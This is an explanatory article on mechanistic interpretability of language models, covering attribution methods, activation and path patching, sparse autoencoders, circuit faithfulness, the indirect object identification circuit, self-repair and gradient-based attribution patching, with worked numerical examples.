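# Locating Mechanisms in Language Models with Attribution and Sparse Autoencoders

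## What are attribution scores and sparse features, and why are they used together?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, including which internal parts produce them and what information those parts carry. Two kinds of method are common in this work on language models. Attribution methods give each internal part a score that estimates how much it affects a chosen output. Sparse autoencoders split the model's internal activity into many features, which are learned directions that often respond to one recognisable thing, such as plural nouns or the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers combine the methods to learn both what a part responds to and how much it affects the behaviour they are studying, since neither method alone provides both.

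### The transformer and its residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that may be hundreds long in a small model and tens of thousands long in a large one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with an attention part and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention part consists of several attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. The MLP works on each position separately. Roughly, it multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. The outputs of the nonlinear function are the activations of the MLP's neurons.

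Heads and MLPs do not overwrite the vector at a position. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the whole model in terms of this running sum, the residual stream:

stream after layer i = stream after layer i−1 + attention output of layer i + MLP output of layer i

The sum starts from the token's initial vector. Every layer reads from the stream by applying a linear map to it, and writes to the stream by adding its output. So whatever a head adds in layer 3 is still there in layer 20, unless a layer in between subtracts it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream into logits, one number for every token in the vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to be the model's next token.

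From here on, "component" means any internal part a researcher can intervene on: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron or a feature.

### A metric and a pair of inputs

No component matters in general. It matters for some behaviour, and a researcher has to turn that behaviour into a single number, the metric. Take the prompt "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" and not "is". The usual metric is the difference between two logits:

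m = logit("are") − logit("is")

A component that raises both verbs by the same amount leaves m unchanged, so m is suited to studying how the model picks between them. The researcher then adds a counterfactual input, here "The parent", that differs from the original in one respect and leads to the other answer. Both prompts contain "The" and are likely to be followed by a verb, but they differ in grammatical number, so a component whose activation changes between them may carry that information.

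This example comes from a standard benchmark for subject-verb agreement, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used to compare methods. The benchmark's harder sentences put a misleading noun between the subject and its verb. After "The athlete that the managers like", the model should predict "does", even though the nearest noun, "managers", is plural.

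An attribution score measures how much m changes when a researcher changes one component. Suppose m is 3.0 on "The parents". The researcher replaces one attention head's activation with its value on "The parent" and lets the rest of the model run as usual. If m drops to 1.8, the head's effect is −1.2. This method is called activation patching, and it measures one component at a time. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the same effects for all components at once.

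An attribution score depends as much on the metric and the inputs as on the component. A head that helps the model choose between singular and plural verbs might score close to zero if the metric compared "are" with "were", because those verbs differ in tense, not number.

### Why single activations looked unreadable

When attribution ranks a neuron first, the obvious next step is to collect the texts that activate it most and look for what they have in common, but often there seemed to be nothing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) had polysemantic neurons in mind when, presenting their paper *Sparse Feature Circuits*, they followed a slide that read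 "We have a circuit!" with one that read "…Now what?"

The leading explanation was superposition. A network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied this in very small networks, including one that had to represent five features in two dimensions. Five directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. This interference does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features are then rarely present together. But each neuron is a single coordinate axis, and it responds to all of the many features whose directions have a component along that axis.

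We have even less reason to expect individual coordinates of the residual stream to be meaningful. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

The superposition view of neurons led to sparse autoencoders, but it is no longer settled. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, and Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, both argue that neurons are more readable than the field had assumed.

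### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If an activation really is a sum of a few directions drawn from a very large set, one can try to learn the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on activations from one place in a model, for instance the residual stream after a middle layer. It rewrites each activation vector x as

x = Σ fᵢ(x) vᵢ + b + ε(x)

Each vᵢ is a feature's direction, a vector of length 1 that is the same for every input. The coefficient fᵢ(x) is the feature's activation on this input, which is zero for most features and positive for the rest. The vector b is a constant offset, and ε(x) is the reconstruction error, the part the SAE fails to reproduce.

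The SAE's encoder computes the coefficients by applying a linear map to x and then a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by its direction and adds up the results. In the original recipe, training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the coefficients. The penalty makes most coefficients zero, but it also shrinks those that should be large. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) replaced the penalty with a TopK rule, which keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the number of active features directly. *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for the open model Llama-3.1-8B, uses both steps, applying the ReLU first and then TopK to the result.

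A case small enough to do by hand has activations of two numbers and an SAE with three features. Let the directions be v₁ = (0.6, 0.8), v₂ = (1, 0) and v₃ = (0, −1), and let b = (0.5, 0). The activation is x = (1.9, 1.5). Suppose that the encoder's linear map returns 2.0, 0.3 and −1.5 for the three features. The ReLU turns −1.5 into 0. TopK with k = 1 keeps only the 2.0, and the decoder produces

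2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) + (0.5, 0) = (1.7, 1.6)

The error, x minus this reconstruction, is (0.2, −0.1). With k = 2, the coefficient 0.3 is also kept, the reconstruction becomes (2.0, 1.6), and the error shrinks to (−0.1, −0.1). Keeping more features generally reduces the error but leaves a longer list to read.

Real SAEs are much larger. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35 per cent in the error term.

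The SAE gives each feature a direction and a coefficient, but no name. To name a feature, a person or another language model reads the texts on which it is most active and proposes a description. If v₁ in the example above fired on plural nouns, one could read the activation as "plural noun, strength 2.0", plus some remainder.

### Circuits, faithfulness and completeness

A single high-scoring component rarely explains a behaviour, so researchers look for a circuit, which is a subset of components and the connections between them thought to produce the behaviour. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron or feature at two token positions as two different nodes, because a plural-noun feature on the subject has a different role from the same feature on a later noun.

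The test of a circuit is ablation, which means replacing activations so as to remove the information they carry. A common choice is mean ablation, where each ablated component takes its average value over a dataset. Write m(M) for the average metric of the full model M, m(∅) for the metric when every component is ablated, and m(C) for the metric when everything outside the circuit C is ablated. Then

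faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Completeness is the same ratio with the circuit's complement, M∖C, in place of C. It measures how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed. Despite the name, a lower value is better, and a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0.

Subtracting m(∅) matters because a fully ablated model may not be neutral between the two verbs. Its components are set to their average values, which still carry information about the kind of task, though not about the particular sentence. In an example where m(∅) is 0.5 and the full model reaches 4.0, the circuit alone gives 3.3 and the model without the circuit gives 1.2.

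| What stays intact | Metric | Share of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4.0 | 1 |
| Circuit only | 3.3 | (3.3 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.8 (faithfulness) |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.2 | (1.2 − 0.5) / 3.5 = 0.2 (completeness) |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0 |

The scores 0.8 and 0.2 add up to 1 only by coincidence. If the model had another route to the right verb, the complement might score 0.6 while the circuit still scored 0.8. The circuit would then be sufficient for most of the behaviour without being necessary for it. Faithfulness can also exceed 1, because some components push towards the wrong verb. A circuit that leaves them out may reach 4.7 when the full model reaches 4.0, which gives a faithfulness of 1.2.

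Both scores also depend on the circuit's size. The whole model, treated as a circuit, is perfectly faithful and complete but uninformative, so researchers look at how few nodes a circuit needs to score well. Arora and colleagues select nodes using 300 pairs of prompts and compute the scores on 40 others, so that quirks of the examples used to find a circuit don't inflate its scores.

### What each kind of evidence is good for

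A circuit can score 1 and 0 and still consist of parts that nobody can interpret, so researchers use two kinds of evidence, neither of which implies the other. Attribution measures how much a part matters for a particular metric and set of inputs. The texts that activate a feature suggest what it represents.

Bricken and colleagues noted that their SAE training objective doesn't use a feature's effect on the model's output, so they could use those effects afterwards as an independent check. A description based on the texts that activate a feature is therefore a hypothesis about what activates it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) argues that showing the feature contributes to an answer requires intervening on it and measuring what changes.

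Templeton and colleagues gave an early demonstration of using the two together. They took the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and measured how the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany" changed when they set each active feature to zero in turn. The five features with the largest effects had readable descriptions (Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers), which are close to the steps a person would go through. Three of these ranked low by activation, with the Lakers feature 70th, California 97th and Los Angeles 162nd. Of the ten features with the largest measured effects, eight were also in the top ten by attribution score, but only three were in the top ten by activation. Templeton and colleagues call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and on other prompts they found vaguer features or none of the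 intermediate steps. The comparison still gives a fair idea of why one would use attribution to choose which features to read.

A feature can be active and seem to have an obvious meaning, yet have no effect on the answer. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, an informal research note from Anthropic, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass. They examined two features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE trained to reproduce what MLP layers compute. Both features were active on the same token of the prompt, had activating texts about green and directly promoted green-related words. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while suppressing the other changed nothing. The second feature fed into later features concerned with hexadecimal colour codes. When the question was "What is the hex value of green?",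 suppressing it changed the answer from the code for green to the code for blue. The label "green" was accurate but too coarse to predict where the feature would matter.

This mismatch is common. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) scored features of two Gemma 2 models by how well the tokens a feature fires on match the tokens its direction points towards in the vocabulary, and by how much amplifying the feature promotes those tokens in the output. Features seldom scored high on both. One early-layer feature fires reliably on the word "primary", but amplifying it does not make the model write about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". *From Input to Output* (2026) reports a milder mismatch in a feature that responds to text about eligibility for programmes and promotes the words "apply" and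 "file". Its input description is accurate, and a reader could probably guess the output from it, but what the feature responds to and what it promotes are still separate facts.

A component can also be influential without anyone being able to name what it represents, and the SAE equation always includes one such component, the reconstruction error ε(x). Marks and colleagues keep this error as a node in their circuits and give it an attribution score like any other node. Removing the error nodes of the residual stream severely disrupts the model and lowers the highest faithfulness their circuits can reach. But an error node is a different leftover vector on each input, with no fixed direction, so it can't be labeled by collecting the texts that activate it. Their circuit for subject-verb agreement includes nodes with labels such as "plural nouns" as well as error nodes identified only by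 layer and token position.

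## How can the parts that matter be found without gradients?

Activation patching requires only forward passes (runs of the model from input to logits), not gradients. A second family of methods splits the logits of a single run into contributions from different components, without intervening on the model.

### Activation patching, step by step

Take the earlier pair of prompts, "The parents" (original) and "The parent" (counterfactual), with the metric m = logit("are") − logit("is"). Activation patching goes as follows:

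1. Run the model on the counterfactual input and store its activations.
2. Run the model on the original input, but overwrite one component's activation with the stored value.
3. Let the later layers recompute from the altered residual stream, and record m.
4. Subtract the value of m from an ordinary run on the original input. The difference is the component's effect.
5. Repeat for the next component.

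Activation patching locates only the components that deal with what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example "The Colosseum is in". Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from the Italian "Il Colosseo è dentro" locates those that deal with the prompt's language.

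Patching also works in the other direction, and the two directions can give different results. In the earlier example, moving a head's activation from the counterfactual run into the original run lowered m from 3.0 to 1.8. If m is −2.0 on "The parent", that drop is 24 per cent of the gap between the prompts. This direction, called noising, tests whether the model needs the head's original activation. Denoising moves the original activation into the counterfactual run and tests whether it is enough to restore the behaviour. For the same head, denoising might raise m only from −2.0 to −1.7, or 6 per cent of the gap.

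So noising roughly tests whether a component is necessary, and denoising whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds only if both words are present. The counterfactual prompt consists of random words. Noising either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Denoising the head alone doesn't restore it, because "Peace" is still missing, but denoising the neuron does. Redundant components give the reverse pattern. If either of two heads can supply the answer, noising one has no effect, but denoising either one restores the answer.

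The neuron in this example also shows how denoising can mislead. Its stored activation already reflects all upstream computation, so restoring it shows that the neuron carries the information, but not that the neuron computed it.

The metric m can also mislead. When denoising, m starts out negative, so a patch that only damages the model may push m towards zero and look like a partial recovery. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately. They still prefer logit differences to probabilities, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

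### Zero, mean and counterfactual ablation

Noising is a kind of ablation that replaces an activation with its counterfactual value (many papers call it resample ablation). An older method replaces the activation with zero. But zero has no special meaning in a model, and later layers may rely on a component's average output as a constant. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found zero ablation noisy, suspected this was why, and instead used mean ablation, which replaces the activation with its average over a dataset. The mean keeps whatever the dataset's examples share, so the choice of dataset determines what the ablation removes.

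Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all these replacements on one scale. Let a be a neuron's activation on the original input, a′ its activation on the counterfactual, and c the midpoint between them. Replacing the activation with v then amounts to a dose of

λ = 2(v − c) / (a − a′)

The original activation sits at +1 and the counterfactual at −1. For a neuron with a = 4, a′ = 2 and a dataset mean of 2.5, the doses are:

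| Replacement | Value | Dose λ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | +1 |
| Dataset mean | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Counterfactual | 2 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −3 |

Here zero ablation changes the neuron's activation twice as much as the counterfactual does. The order could be different for another neuron, which makes ablation scores hard to compare across components.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified one-block model, that the effect of patching a component depends on how much its activation differs between the two inputs, while the effect of removing it depends on its activation on one input. Neither effect bounds the other. If a neuron's activation is 4 on both prompts, patching it has no effect, but setting it to zero may ruin the answer, since the neuron might signal that a verb comes next, which both prompts require.

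*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists two more options: replacing an activation with the constant that minimises the model's loss, and adding random noise to the input embeddings. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of corruption and metric could change which components appear to matter. It also found tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model into states that never occur on real text.

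### Path patching isolates one connection

Patching a head changes the input of everything downstream, so its score mixes many routes to the output. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, measures one route from a sending head to a receiver. It takes four forward passes:

1. Run the counterfactual input and store the activations.
2. Run the original input and store the activations.
3. Run the original input again with the sender at its counterfactual value and every other head held at its original value. Record what the receiver would now compute. No other head can react, so the change reaches the receiver only through the residual stream and the MLPs.
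4. Run the original input once more with only the receiver set to the recorded value. Everything after it recomputes as usual, and the change in m is the effect of this connection.

The receiver can be the final logits or a later head's query, key, or value vectors. The query and key vectors determine where the head attends, and the value vectors determine what it copies from there.

### What exhaustive patching costs

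Each patched run measures the effect of one component at one token position for one pair of prompts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and 3,072 neurons. Suppose there are 300 pairs of 15-token prompts and the hardware runs 100 forward passes a second. Suppose also that each layer has one SAE with 1 million features, about the size of the smallest that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet.

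| Component | Number in the model | Runs for one pair | Runs for 300 pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 144 | 2,160 | 648,000 | 1.8 hours |
| Neurons | 36,864 | 552,960 | 166 million | 19 days |
| SAE features | 12 million | 180 million | 54 billion | 17 years |

The last row overestimates the time because a researcher can skip any feature that is inactive on both inputs, where patching would only replace zero with zero. With 300 features active per token in each run, at most 600 per layer and position remain, which cuts the job to just under four days. That estimate is for a very small model. If a forward pass took a hundred times as long, the job would take about a year.

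Connections between features take even longer to test than the features themselves. With 600 candidate features in each of 12 layers, one token position has about 24 million pairs of features in different layers. Even at one pass per pair, covering all positions and prompts would take 34 years for GPT-2 small. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) describes the usual compromise, which is to screen all components with a fast gradient estimate and patch only a shortlist.

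### Reading contributions off a single run

Direct logit attribution needs just one forward pass. The final residual stream is a sum of component outputs, and the logits are a linear function of it, except that the model first normalises the stream, which includes dividing it by a number s that grows with its size. With s held at its actual value, component i contributes

dᵢ = (u_are − u_is) · cᵢ / s

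to m, where cᵢ is the component's output at the last position and u_are and u_is are the directions that the model's final matrix assigns to the two verbs. If cᵢ = (2, 1), u_are − u_is = (0.5, −0.2) and s = 2, the contribution is (1.0 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. Apart from a constant, the contributions of all components add up to m.

This measures only the direct effect. A head that passes crucial information to a later head can score close to zero, and a component at an earlier token position has no direct effect, because the logits come from the last position.

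The narrowness of direct logit attribution is sometimes useful. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) looks for heads that resolve a conflict between contradictory examples in a prompt. Patching in activations from a prompt without the conflict leaves nothing to resolve, so heads that only detect the conflict look as if they resolve it. Direct logit attribution avoids this problem because it doesn't change the model's activations.

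Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DePass*, extend the idea to indirect routes. Their method splits each residual-stream vector into parts, for example one part per input token or per head, and carries the parts through the remaining layers separately. Attention weights and neuron activations stay at the values from the ordinary run. With attention fixed, a head is a linear map and treats each part on its own. A neuron is harder, because its activation depends on all the parts together. DePass divides the neuron's output among them by a softmax, giving part p the share

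exp(w · xₚ) / Σ_q exp(w · x_q)

where w holds the neuron's input weights and xₚ is part p of its input. The parts always add up to the model's actual activations.

One DePass case study traces an SAE feature back to input tokens. In a sentence about climate change and urban planning, a feature for climate change has an activation of 15.7 on the word "change". DePass attributes 16.5 to "climate" and only 0.6 to "change" itself, and negative contributions from other tokens bring the total down to 15.7.

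Hong and colleagues also ranked heads and neurons in Llama-2-7b-chat. Accuracy fell faster when they removed the components ranked highest by DePass than when they removed those ranked highest by activation size or a gradient method. In another test, they gave models false information, used a linear probe to detect an "untruthful" signal, and masked the tokens DePass traced the signal to. The false information lowered Llama-2-7b-chat's accuracy on a set of factual questions from 57.5 per cent to 10.2 per cent. Masking the tokens flagged by the probe itself raised accuracy to 25.7 per cent, while masking those identified by DePass raised it to 43.1 per cent. But on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of misleading questions, masking by the probe alone worked better for both Qwen2 models.

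I would not read too much into the exact sums. Under the softmax rule, a part that adds nothing to a neuron's input still gets a share, because exp(0) = 1. Hong and colleagues also tried two other rules. Masking the top-ranked tenth of tokens cut the probability of the right answer by 81 per cent with the softmax, compared with 65 and 59 per cent with the alternatives. That supports the softmax as a practical choice, though all three rules divide up the same total. Because the method holds the attention weights fixed, it also doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

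### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues found the best-known circuit from this kind of work, which performs indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should predict "Mary". The metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of them. The counterfactual sentences used the same templates with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

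Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They patched the path from each head to the logits and found three heads whose replacement sharply lowered the metric. They called these heads name movers because, at the last position, the heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name they attend to. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to.

Path patching into the name movers' queries pointed to four earlier heads that help explain why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Replacing what these heads send makes the name movers attend more to the first "John", so they are called S-inhibition heads, with S for subject. The S-inhibition heads attend mainly to the second "John", and path patching into their values led to two kinds of head active at that position. Duplicate token heads attend to the first "John", and induction heads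 attend to the word after it, relying on previous token heads that copied "John" there.

Together, the heads detect the repeated name, steer attention away from it and copy the remaining name. The full circuit has 26 heads, and when every other head is mean-ablated, the metric stays at 87 per cent of its value in the full model. If repetition rules a name out, mentioning Mary a second time should confuse the model. GPT-2 small did prefer the wrong name 23 per cent of the time when an extra sentence mentioned Mary, compared with 0.4 per cent when it mentioned John.

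The circuit did worse on a harder test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. The two scores should stay similar if the circuit contains everything relevant. A search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the scores differ by up to 3.09, nearly the whole original score. The analysis also left the MLPs alone, although the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer.

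### Which information do the heads pass on?

Patching a head replaces its entire output vector, so the circuit shows that the S-inhibition heads send something to the name movers without showing what. Wang and colleagues went some way towards an answer by constructing inputs that changed the name, its position or both, and patching the S-inhibition heads' outputs from these. The metric came out as follows:

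| Name signal | Position signal kept | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Two names swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the metric, but position has the larger effect. The metric is roughly 2.31 P + 0.99 N, where P is 1 if the position is kept and −1 if it is inverted, and N is 1, 0 or −1 if the name is kept, random or swapped. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, which suggests that the position signal encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John". Wang and colleagues could not specify the signals further, and looking for them inside the heads' outputs required SAEs.

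### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues ablated the three name movers they knew of to check whether they had found them all. The metric fell by only 5 per cent because other heads compensated, and they labelled eight of these heads "backup name movers". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a drop of 0.28 from 2.57 for the same three heads. Removing the three and the eight backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

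This compensation by later components is called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) measures it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the ablated head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Wang and colleagues guessed that self-repair was caused by dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ruled this out as the general explanation by finding self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. When they ablated its middle attention layers, later layers restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair after ablating single heads in several model families on ordinary text, but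 the amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes restored more than was lost.

Part of self-repair comes from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this accounts for up to 30 per cent of self-repair. Another part comes from components that oppose earlier ones. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head removes both effects, and the logit falls by only 0.3x. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) studies Llama 3.1 8B and separates the contributions of normalisation, reduced suppression of the predicted token by other heads, and the response of backup heads.

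Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components oppose the signal all along, in proportion to its strength, so their opposition fades as the signal does and nothing needs to switch on. If so, a component's contribution should follow a straight line as the dose λ goes from +1 to −1. It did for 68 of 81 neurons and other directions across four models on a true-or-false task (52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it), and for seven of the ten IOI heads they could test. This is good evidence that much self-repair comes from opposition that was already present. But they chose the 81 directions for their links to words like "true" and "false", and three of the IOI heads did not fit, so I doubt this explains every case.

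Whatever the mechanism of repair, ablation underrates both the component that normally performs the task and the backup that could replace it. Direct logit attribution overrates a name mover, because it credits the head with its full contribution even though removing it would barely change the model's output. Rushing and Nanda think most circuits can still be found, because a few components matter far more than the rest and stand out even after partial repair. Components of borderline importance are more likely to be misclassified.

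Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with the three known name movers already removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grows. For the 141 other heads in GPT-2 small, this takes 284 forward passes per batch of prompts. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen non-backup head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent when heads were ranked by ordinary single ablation. The figure fell to 40 per cent when they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method depends on already knowing which heads the backups stand in for.

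## How does one backward pass estimate every part's effect, and when is it wrong?

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a faster substitute for activation patching. It estimates the same effects from the gradient of the metric m. The gradient at an activation gives the rate at which m changes as each number in the activation changes.

### From a Taylor expansion to a score

Let a be a component's activation on the original input and a′ its activation on the counterfactual. Write m(a) for the metric as a function of this one activation, with all later layers free to recompute. Activation patching measures m(a′) − m(a). A first-order Taylor expansion replaces the function with a straight line that has the right slope at a:

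m(a′) ≈ m(a) + ∇m(a) · (a′ − a)

The estimated effect is therefore ∇m(a) · (a′ − a), the dot product of the gradient and the change in activation. If the attention head from the earlier example outputs (1.0, 2.0) on "The parents" and (0.5, 3.0) on "The parent", and the gradient is (0.8, −0.6), the estimate is 0.8 × (−0.5) + (−0.6) × 1.0 = −1.0. Activation patching gave −1.2 for this head, so the linear estimate is a sixth too small in magnitude.

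The speed comes from backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training. It starts at m and applies the chain rule backwards through the layers, computing the gradient at every activation on the way, so one backward pass supplies the gradient for every component. The whole procedure takes two forward passes, one on the original input and one on the counterfactual, and one backward pass from m, however many components there are. For the 300 prompt pairs in GPT-2 small, that takes about 12 seconds if a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, compared with almost four days for patching the active SAE features one at a time. The time saved grows with the size of the model. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

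Scoring SAE features requires no extra passes through the model's layers. If a feature has direction vᵢ and its coefficient changes from fᵢ to fᵢ′, its score is (fᵢ′ − fᵢ) × (vᵢ · ∇m), where ∇m is the gradient of m with respect to the activation that the SAE reconstructs.

Kramár and colleagues use these scores to shortlist components for activation patching, which reveals any whose effect the gradient overestimated. They focus on false negatives because a component that wrongly scores near zero never makes the shortlist. They also average the absolute values of the scores over prompt pairs, because the scores of a component that raises m on some prompts and lowers it on others could otherwise cancel out.

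### Scoring connections

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the method to edges, the connections between components. If component i sends its output to component j, the edge's score is

(aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · ∂m/∂hⱼ

where hⱼ is the input of j. The residual stream is a sum, so a change in i's output arrives at j's input unaltered, and the same backward pass already supplies the gradient there. Zhang and Wang scored all 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small on 100 examples in 1.6 seconds.

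Edge attribution patching keeps the k edges with the largest absolute scores as the circuit. Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC, which tests edges one at a time by activation patching, on three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand. Edge attribution patching came closer to the hand-made circuit on two tasks, and ACDC came closer on the third.

The individual scores were much less impressive as estimates of effect size. On a small model that completes Python docstrings, they explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the edges' true effects, and the fitted line suggested that they were about twice too large. When one badly misjudged edge was moved gradually from its original value to its counterfactual value, m rose quickly at first and then levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect. Scores like these can help select the edges of a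 circuit even when they are too inaccurate to use as effect sizes. Running ACDC on the edges kept after the first pruning improved the result further.

The metric also needs a nonzero gradient at the unpatched model. Some researchers use the KL divergence to measure how far a patch moves the model's predictions. It is zero when the predictions are unchanged and positive otherwise, so the unpatched model is at its minimum, where the gradient is zero and every edge therefore scores zero. A logit difference doesn't have this problem.

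### Two functions that mislead the gradient

The estimate is exact if m follows a straight line from a to a′. Two examples with a single number show what happens when it doesn't.

The gradient estimate can miss a component's effect when patching in one direction and overstate it in the other. Suppose the metric is m(a) = ReLU(a − 1), which is zero up to a = 1 and then rises with slope 1. Patching a from 0 to 3 raises the metric from 0 to 2, so the true effect is 2, but the slope at a = 0 is 0, so the estimate is 0 × 3 = 0. Patching a from 3 to 0 has a true effect of −2, but the slope at a = 3 is 1, so the estimate is 1 × (−3) = −3.

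If m(a) = a² and a moves from 1 to 3, the metric goes from 1 to 9, a change of 8. The slope at a = 1 is 2, so the estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The next term of the Taylor expansion, ½ m″(a)(a′ − a)², equals ½ × 2 × 4 = 4, and adding it gives the correct change of 8. Adding this term doesn't improve the estimate for the ReLU, because the ReLU's second derivative at 0 is also 0.

### Averaging the gradient along the path

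Integrated gradients, a method that predates its use inside language models, handles both examples. It multiplies the change in activation by the average gradient along the straight path from a to a′:

(a′ − a) · average of ∇m over the path

For the ReLU, the slope is 0 on the first third of the path and 1 on the rest, so the average slope is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2. For a², the average slope between 1 and 3 is 4, so the estimate is 2 × 4 = 8.

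| Estimate | ReLU(a − 1), 0 to 3 | a², 1 to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × change | 0 | 4 |
| With the second-order term | 0 | 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 2 | 8 |
| True effect | 2 | 8 |

The result is exact because integrating a slope gives back the total change. In practice, researchers evaluate the gradient at a limited number of points. With ten evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.6 and so on up to 3), the slope is 1 at seven of them, so the ReLU estimate is 2.1.

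To match activation patching, the path has to move one component while the others stay at their original values, so the compute again grows with the number of components. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, so using ten points on the path for each head takes 10,240 backward passes per prompt. Zhang and Wang estimate that this takes about 25 GPU-days for one task.

EAP-IG avoids the extra computation by moving all components at once, so ten points take ten passes regardless of the number of edges. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of the field, credits Hanna and colleagues with adding integrated gradients to edge attribution patching in this way. Zhang and Wang point out that the resulting scores include interactions between components. Suppose m = ab and both a and b go from 0 to 1. Patching either one alone changes nothing, because the other is still 0. On the joint path, each scores ½,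 so the scores add up to the joint effect of 1, but neither equals the effect of patching that component alone.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

An error similar to the one in the ReLU example can occur in any attention head. A head computes a score for each position from a query and a key, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. If two positions have scores of 8 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.9997. If patching the first position's key lowers its score to −2, its weight falls to 0.12. But the softmax is almost flat at the original score, with a slope of about 0.0003, so the gradient gives an estimated fall of only 0.003.

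Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind among queries and keys. Their version of the method, AtP*, recomputes the softmax with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two additional forward passes.

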